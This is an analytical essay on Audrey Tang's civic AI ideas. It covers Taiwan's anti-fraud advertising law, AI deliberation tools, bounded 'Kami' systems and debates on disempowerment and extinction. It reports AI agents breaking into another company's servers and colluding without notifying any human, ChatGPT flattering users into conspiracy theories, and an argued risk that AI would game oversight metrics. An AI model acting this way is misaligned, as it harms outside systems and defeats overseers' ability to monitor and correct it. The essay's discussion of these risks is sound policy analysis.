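Tang had wanted advertisers to prove they were people with a digital signature, and anything unsigned to be treated as coming from a bot by default. The Act requires platforms to verify everyone who places or pays for an advertisement, by digital signature or an equally secure method, and to disclose who they are. This is stricter than putting a warning label on unsigned advertisements. Platforms must also label any AI-generated or deepfaked image of a person.

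Parliament also made a platform jointly liable with the advertiser for compensating victims if the platform knows of a fraudulent advertisement and fails to act. Platforms must remove an advertisement within 24 hours of an official notice, according to *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners.

For serious violations, such as ignoring removal orders, the Act lets the ministry fine a platform up to NT$100 million and, after convening an expert panel, order internet providers to slow its traffic. If that fails, the ministry can have the site blocked. These powers over traffic could not be used immediately, because the Act left the cabinet to decide when they would start. In June 2025, Winkler Partners noted that the ministry had yet to issue the rules defining a serious violation.

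The duties to verify and disclose took effect on 1 January 2025 and apply to Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok. Parliament amended the Act in January 2026, but the list of changed articles in the Presidential Office's *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例* (2026) does not include those on advertising platforms.

### Did the advertisements disappear?

Scam advertisements continued to appear in Taiwan. The Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in September 2026 that Meta had removed 10.9 million of them there since March 2024, or roughly 380,000 a month. Between October 2025 and March 2026, when Tang was writing that scam advertisements were gone, TikTok took down 45,063 after reports from the authorities. These had evidently got past TikTok's own checks.

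Removal counts cannot show whether the problem shrank, though. They rise when scammers post more and also when platforms get better at catching them. Meta's count also begins in the month of the assembly, so there is no earlier period to compare it with. A better measure would be the number of scam advertisements people saw each month, starting before the law. Tang's essay does not include that number or a figure for money lost.

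The number of fraud cases is a poor measure of whether the rules on advertising worked. It includes scams that never involved an advertisement, so a later fall would not prove that the rules were responsible. Total losses have the same weakness, and a few very large frauds can change them substantially. The case numbers do show why the government wanted to act. *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*, from the Control Yuan, the state's watchdog body, records 34,947 new telephone and online fraud cases in 2019 and a rise every year until 2023.

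In March 2024 Tang said that Facebook had "complied magically" with the earlier investment-scam law without a single fine. In May 2025, the Taipei Times reported, the ministry fined Meta NT$500,000 for each of two advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them. At the end of June it fined the company another NT$15 million (about US$500,000) over 23 cases, and the newspaper quoted the ministry as finding "a major systematic oversight" in how Facebook managed advertisements. The June fine was small for a company of Meta's size, a problem the assembly's participants had worried about.

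Some kinds of scam may well have declined. In May 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs opened a mailbox for public figures to report fakes of themselves. According to the ministry's *數發部與Google、LINE及Meta公私協力 強化網路防詐措施* (2024), 44 had joined by the end of August, and some said the impersonation was coming under control. Platforms did not have to verify advertisers under the new Act until four months later, so the Act's identity checks cannot explain the reported improvement.

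Other explanations are possible. Google had restricted financial advertising in Taiwan to authorised firms since 2022, and LINE accepted investment advertisements only from approved institutions, as 劉 (2024) reported. Under the older securities law, platforms faced fines of NT$120,000 for leaving a reported investment scam online for over 24 hours, according to Chung and Chung in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*. The government later opened a platform where anyone could report a scam, which the Ministry of Digital Affairs describes in *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*. Scammers may also have moved to private messages and friend requests, which advertising rules do not cover. The ministry's priorities for 2026 include warnings in both.

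The legal scholar 羅 argues in *詐欺犯罪危害防制條例「類落地」條款之法制建構與前瞻* that years of moral persuasion and administrative guidance had achieved little with the platforms, and praises the Act for allowing blocking as a sanction. If that is right, whatever success Taiwan has had owes more to enforceable duties than to the deliberation. The deliberation could still have helped, since public support can make a tough law easier to pass, but the assembly's contribution is hard to isolate because the cabinet would probably have proposed much of the Act anyway.

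### When the software writes the summary

The Taiwanese assembly kept AI out of the substance of the discussion, but experiments elsewhere have let a model write the group's common position.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One model drafted several group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the software showed the group the likely winner. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

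That advantage is real but modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members also never spoke to one another. This should matter a great deal to Tang, because having strangers separately approve a good statement does little for the relationships that assistive intelligence is supposed to strengthen. People in the Taiwanese rooms produced no joint text, but each had to listen to nine others.

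AI facilitation may also discourage people from taking part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Those who read about deliberation facilitated by AI were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, than those who read about deliberation facilitated by humans. The experiment measured reactions to a description, so people who try such a system might feel differently.

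The more serious worry is that a summary leaves out minority views. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected opinions from 3,000 people and had 4,500 others judge summaries of those opinions. They trained an automatic scorer on these judgments and used it to compare 18 language models. The models tended to underrepresent minority positions, and the order in which they received the opinions could bias their summaries. Newer models may do better, but a short summary written to please most readers still has little room for the views of the few who disagree.

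The Habermas Machine's second round partly protects minority views. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements gave the minority's criticisms more than proportional weight. This works only if dissenters notice what is missing and are willing to say so. Someone who reads a fluent statement of what "the group" thinks may go along with it, so the summary can change the opinions it was meant to report.

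Tang's preferred safeguard is to keep participants' original words available. Talk to the City, which the AI Objectives Institute applied to the 2023 Polis results, shows the quotations behind each cluster of opinion, and Tang says participants can correct how the model has interpreted them. Organisers could also summarise the contributions several times in shuffled order to see which points recur, and publish the main objections next to the points of agreement.

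These precautions would be worth taking with human summaries too. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' short summary of the results highlights the 85 percent who wanted platforms to take primary responsibility and a 2.6-point rise in support for detecting AI-generated content. It leaves out the slightly larger share who gave that responsibility to the government and the 27.5-point fall in support for disclosing algorithms. Liu repeats this selection. Readers can catch the omissions only because the ministry published the full results below the summary.

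## Civic AI and the challenge of autonomous agents, 2025 and 2026

By late 2025 Tang was also warning about "addictive intelligence", meaning AI that holds people's attention and gradually takes over their choices. Tang treats it as the opposite of assistive intelligence. It weakens people's ability to decide at all, unlike a slanted summary, which can mislead people but still leaves the decision to them.

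The standard case is a social media feed whose company has the algorithm maximise the time people spend on screens. Tang says such a feed will start out with interesting content and good conversations. In an interview on the podcast Doom Debates (2026), Tang says it ends up showing short videos that users never subscribed to and keep watching, although they wish they didn't want them.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on which of two answers users preferred. By Tang's account, for about three days it flattered people so much that it would confirm a conspiracy theory about vaccines. Tang also imagines four family members who each plan the same trip with an assistant that agrees with them, then quarrel and travel separately. Tang would rather have all four in one conversation with an AI that coaches the group.

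Tang objects to the phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person checks or approves what an AI does. Tang compares that person to a hamster on a wheel, which may enjoy the exercise but has no say in where the wheel goes. Likewise, someone can take part in every step of a process without controlling its purpose. Tang instead wants "AI in the loop of humanity", where people set the purpose and AI helps with what they are already doing together.

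Tang's example is Green Earth, a project that began with the social network Bluesky. Users say in their own words what they want to see more of, and the software re-sorts their feeds to put posts that connect opposing views at the top. Users choose the aim, but the software still determines which posts connect people.

The contrast between assistive and addictive AI leaves out systems that take control away from people without being addictive. If a company handed its purchasing to an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, the staff would lose control of purchasing even if nobody enjoyed using the agent. Tang seems to recognise this, and in the same interview mentions "autonomous" and "threatening" intelligence alongside the addictive kind.

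### The case against top-down alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI act on human values. In the November 2025 AI Frontiers essay, Tang argues that a few companies cannot do this for everyone. They choose the training data and objectives, and when a model goes wrong, they patch it according to their own view of what is acceptable. They may publish a principle such as "be helpful", but the public does not see how they apply it. Values also conflict in different ways in different places. A model that puts free expression first may be easier for scammers to use.

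Tang's main example of a better way is the March 2024 assembly. In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang said the assembly had led to a 94 percent fall in scam advertisements that impersonated someone, a more limited claim than the essay makes.

The essay's evidence about the models themselves is a chart comparing GPT's answers to questions about values with those of people in different countries. The further a country's culture is from that of the United States, the less GPT's answers resemble those of its people. Tang also points to Facebook, whose central moderators failed to stop military-run disinformation against the Rohingya in Myanmar. Tang thinks Community Notes did better because it left moderation decisions to users.

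All this suggests that companies get local matters wrong, but not that every value should be local. Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, asked whether "try not to make humanity go extinct" would be a good top-down instruction. Tang replied that a system maximising the chance of survival could sacrifice anything the instruction did not include. Shapira answered that such a goal was badly specified, and that somebody could still specify it better from the top. Shapira's argument is stronger, because a rule against helping people make biological weapons, for example, should not vary from town to town.

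Tang proposes three measures. Companies would publish plain-language specifications of how a model should behave and keep a public history of revisions. The model could cite the clause behind an answer, so that journalists and researchers could compare its behavior with the specification. They would still need to run their own tests, because a model can cite a rule that had little effect on its answer.

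Portability would make it easier to leave a service. Tang wants AI services to offer the kind that Utah's Digital Choice Act requires of social networks, which must let users take their connections elsewhere, much as people keep their phone number when they change carriers. But portability puts pressure on a company only if its customers want to leave, and an addictive product gives them little desire to.

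The remaining lever is the community-scale assistant, a model tuned to one community's history, dialect and norms. Companies usually train chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better and rewarding the model for the kind they prefer. Tang favours "Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback", which applies bridging to training by rewarding the model for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

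Suppose a town is arguing about a wind farm and asks its assistant to explain the plan. An answer that delights supporters and angers opponents would earn a lower reward than one both sides consider fair. Over many rounds, the model would learn to write answers that both sides consider fair.

This method shares a weakness with the Uber consultation, where both sides could accept a statement that left the actual dispute open. The reward also measures acceptance rather than accuracy, so it can favor a mistake that opposed groups share. Tang says all the proposed tools are already in use, but the example for this one is Polis, which sorts votes and does not train a language model. Tang's plan to reduce the power of the leading AI companies also begins with their cooperation, because Tang wants them to "move first" by opening up their specifications.

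### Care ethics and the Kami

Tang developed a fuller programme with Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They set out its principles in *6-Pack of Care* (2025), an episode of the podcast Accelerating AI Ethics, and launched it at the institute the following March, according to RadicalxChange's *Civic AI Launches at Oxford* (2026). *Civic AI* describes AI "that answers to the people it affects", in the form of many small systems that a community can own, inspect, correct and switch off.

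The Mandarin name, 仁工智慧, is a pun on 人工智慧, the ordinary term for AI in Taiwan, as the host of a June interview on SayIt (2026) explains. Tang replaces the first character, 人 ("human"), with 仁, which sounds the same and means benevolence or care for others.

The theory comes from care ethics, especially the work of political theorist Joan Tronto. Care ethics begins with people's needs and their dependence on one another, rather than with general rules or with adding up good and bad outcomes. In 1990 Berenice Fisher and Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the recipient responds. Tronto later added a fifth, "caring with" others. Tang and Green turn these phases into five principles for institutions and add a sixth about limits.

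| Principle | Question for the institution |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | What do the people closest to the problem see that the institution misses? |
| Responsibility | Who is accountable, with what authority, and what happens if they fail? |
| Competence | Does the system work in practice, can people audit it, and does it fail safely? |
| Responsiveness | Can the people affected contest a result and force a repair? |
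| Solidarity | Do the surrounding rules reward cooperation and let people leave? |
| Symbiosis | Does the system stay local and limited, and is it ready to end? |

Tang and Green call each local system a Kami, after the Japanese spirits that belong to one place, such as a river or an old tree. Like these spirits, the system should not seek control beyond its own place. Tang wants engineers to build in a cap on resources, an end date, and a requirement for a new democratic decision before the system takes on anything else.

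Suppose a care home wants a Kami that turns the day staff's notes into a summary for the night shift. The manager first asks residents, relatives and night staff what the handover usually misses. They mention small things, such as a resident who eats only when she sits by the window. The home names one person who is responsible for the summaries and can stop them. For the first month, the day staff keep writing their own handovers, and the manager compares them with the Kami's summaries.

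A daughter finds that her mother, who could not reach her lunch tray, is recorded in the summary as having "refused lunch". The daughter can have the record corrected, and the home must check other residents' records for the same error. If the supplier does nothing, the home can take its data elsewhere. The system shuts down after a year unless residents, families and staff vote to renew it, and extending it to medication or staff rotas requires a separate decision.

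Tang illustrates the last principle with a father whose health improved. A system should step back when people need less help, and the most dangerous kind keeps finding reasons to stay useful.

Tang and Green admit that "local scope is a design choice, not proof of community control". In the care home, for example, a resident with dementia may be unable to contest a record, and relatives and staff have interests of their own. Asking the six questions will reveal this problem, but somebody still has to decide who speaks for the resident.

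Tang gives two reasons for keeping each system narrow, and the second is much better. The first, on a page about the Kami from the Civic AI Network, is the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single algorithm is best at every class of problem. But the theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones nobody will ever have, and general-purpose models are already good at many real ones. The second reason is that people can check a narrow system. Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, says that testers can work out how to check an AI that only folds proteins or only folds clothes. An AI that can do anything, and whose users let it decide what to do, is the hardest to check.

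### Would bounded systems survive competition?

Civic AI allows for agents. RadicalxChange describes the Kami as AI agents, and Tang and Green have written instructions for an agent to read before it becomes a Kami. But Tang opposes agents with open-ended jobs. Asked about agents in a May 2026 interview (SayIt, 2026), Tang recommended an app for avoiding jet lag as an example of a "specific, scoped tool".

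In a conversation they later published, plex and Tang discussed whether such tools can last when others build agents without those limits. plex, who writes under that name and has worked in AI safety for a decade, calls boundedness "an unstable property" and thinks unbounded systems will make more money. Many customers would happily tell an AI to build them a billion-dollar company and leave it to work alone. A firm that keeps people involved in each decision pays for their time and waits for their answers, so it loses to a firm that does not. The same pressure acts on the systems themselves, since a capable one tends to gain influence.

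Tang had already conceded a good deal of this, saying that "a maximizing agent beats satisficing agents by default". A maximising agent pursues as much of something as it can get, while a satisficing one stops when it has enough. Tang proposes changing the conditions under which they compete, and cites as a precedent the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying refrigerants. Tang says the treaty set firm deadlines before replacements were ready to sell at scale, which forced companies to develop them.

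plex replied that the replacements were fairly good and cost little, and that nobody has held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic value. Even if Tang is right about the history, there is a further difficulty. A refrigerant is a known chemical that a laboratory can identify, whereas plex expects a company to find it much cheaper to conceal how unbounded its AI is than others would to detect it.

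Tang also hopes for a world where defence is easier than attack, so that communities with modest systems could defend themselves against ambitious ones. But Tang agreed with plex that, without a way to punish rule-breakers, whoever devotes the least to looking after people will win. Local systems therefore need an authority above them strong enough to restrain the largest developers, and Civic AI does not provide one.

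### What a community cannot switch off

Shapira objects that AI could advance too quickly for people to learn to govern it by trial and error, as they do with most technologies. He imagines a company leaving a model alone for a week and returning to find that it has built dozens of generations of successors, each more capable than the last. There would be no time for a second try, and a local community's precautions would offer it almost no protection.

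Tang answered that communities would have their own AI. In Taiwan, people report new kinds of online scam, while software recognises the familiar ones and starts the takedown process. Tang also borrowed the historian Yuval Harari's argument that crops domesticated farmers, even though plants are thousands of times slower than people. Shapira pointed out that farmers have changed the apple a great deal to suit themselves and might one day make apples without trees. The analogy does little to support Tang's case, since farmers decide the conditions under which a crop survives.

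In writing, Tang and Green are more careful, saying that Civic AI complements the leading laboratories' alignment work and "does not solve the control problem from inside a frontier model". Civic AI governs places where people already use AI, such as care homes, classrooms and councils. *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, likewise calls the technical methods "indispensable".

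The answer is honest, but it concedes Shapira's main point. A care home can switch off its own summaries but has no power over a model that a company is training on another continent. Tang's AI Frontiers essay ends by calling the people "the alignment system we have been waiting for", which, on this account, promises more than Civic AI can deliver.

### When the help works too well

The most troubling objection for Tang is that people could lose power to AI even without a hostile machine or a reckless company. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they depend on people to take part. As AI replaces human work and thought, that dependence weakens, and votes and consumer choices may lose their force. Speaking to Tang, plex described the same process as millions of small decisions to hand something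 over because it is convenient, and thought it could take only a few years.

The care home's summaries could work this way. If they are good, the night staff will stop asking the day staff questions, and new employees will never learn what to ask. By the time of the yearly vote, there may be no one left who knows how to run the home without the system. Each vote to renew it would be sensible, but people would still gradually lose control of it.

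Tang proposed making people's preferences so visible that nobody could overlook a growing gap between what they want and what AI systems do. Local dashboards could track measures such as "polarization per minute". plex thought this would delay the problem, but warned that a capable AI would learn to produce good numbers while actual conditions got worse. Tang replied that moral questions are much easier to settle within one community, and that communities can then negotiate broader agreements. plex objected that each community could be content with its own arrangements while all of them together drifted toward an outcome none of them wanted.

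A better reply is in a May 2026 talk, where Tang said that people should judge Civic AI by whether it increases a community's capacity to care for itself and for others. To measure that, the home would have to switch the system off for a week now and then and see how well the staff managed. If they did worse each time, the system would be failing Tang's test, even if everyone said in a satisfaction survey that they liked it.

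plex still expected that safe superhuman AI would require a general theory of alignment, but called Tang's work on coordination "among the most useful approaches I've seen people take". They also agreed on one good outcome, in which humanity becomes coordinated enough to recognise that the next step is unsafe and not take it.

### Extinction and the pace of development

In 2023 Tang signed the statement that made reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". Asked by Shapira for a probability, Tang answered "Not a Number", the result a computer gives for an undefined calculation. Tang thinks of risk as capability divided by visibility, and researchers cannot yet reliably see what happens inside the leading models. Tang therefore said only that the chance lies between 0 and 100 percent. By contrast, Tang put the chance that nuclear war halves the world's population by 2100 at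 roughly 50 percent.

Shapira objected that even a very uncertain person can rule out a probability as low as one in a million. He is right that a range this wide gives no guidance on how much to give up for safety, though Tang did have a view on that. Shapira wanted governments to prepare a shared off switch for AI chips. Tang called this defensible but politically improbable, and preferred to invest in measuring the danger and in model designs that are easier to inspect. A design with a smaller internal memory would give inspectors less to search, but they would still have to work out what the numbers in it mean.

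Tang also has a political reason for not leading with extinction. Before September 2001, stronger cockpit doors would have cost a great deal, and success would have meant that nothing happened. Voters tire of paying for such precautions. Tang therefore promotes better coordination for benefits that people can see every year, such as less polarisation, and expects it to avert extinction "as a side effect". This case may be easier to win, but a country can become less polarised without gaining more control over the most powerful models.

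In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a talk on 31 July, published on SayIt (2026), Tang took the letter to mean that developers should stop training AI systems "as slaves" and see them as "agents of love". In the sentence Tang quoted, the signatories asked for technical and governance tools and did not mention love.

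*There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) is much closer to the letter. Tang wrote that hundreds of the agents had colluded and that none had tried to notify a human. Tang described the safety researchers warning of extinction as friends and compared them to the first row of a breakwater facing a giant wave. By then the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work permanently on site. Tang thought voluntary promises were not enough, because whoever stops first falls behind rivals who have promised nothing. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026) records in *AI 滅世在即？* that Tang again brought up the Montreal Protocol. In January Tang had used the ozone case to argue against leading with an off switch, and now used it to support binding international rules.

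In Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, Anirudh Dinesh argued instead that the July incident was a chain of poor human decisions and that people should treat AI as engineering rather than mythology. Both readings can be true, since people's mistakes gave the agents an opportunity and the agents took it. Either way, the companies made the decisions, and no local community had a say.

Tang does not want everything to slow down. On Japanese television in September, Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, which range from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation should speed up because it is known to be safe and helps countries cooperate. Tang would redirect computing power to such uses from systems nobody understands. A heading in *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026), the transcript of an August talk in Mandarin, gives a similar rule: experiment freely where harm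 can be undone, and tighten testing, accountability and institutional limits where it cannot.

Asked in the September interview whether AI would wipe out humanity, Tang said irreversible harm was serious enough. If an AI wrecked the systems behind video calls and shared documents, countries could not work together online in the next pandemic, and the virus might do dozens of times more damage.

Tang also discussed AI that trains AI. OpenAI had explained in July that its large model Sol handled the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from fairly brief instructions. Tang did not think this was necessarily dangerous, because the smaller model is usually less capable. The worry is a large model training an even larger one, and Shapira's scenario begins at that point.

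The same general-purpose model can translate a letter and break into a server, so computing power that improves one skill may well improve the other. Sorting AI by use would be a sensible way to set the pace if each use had its own model. Tang proposes building separate models for separate purposes, but plex expects these bounded systems to lose.
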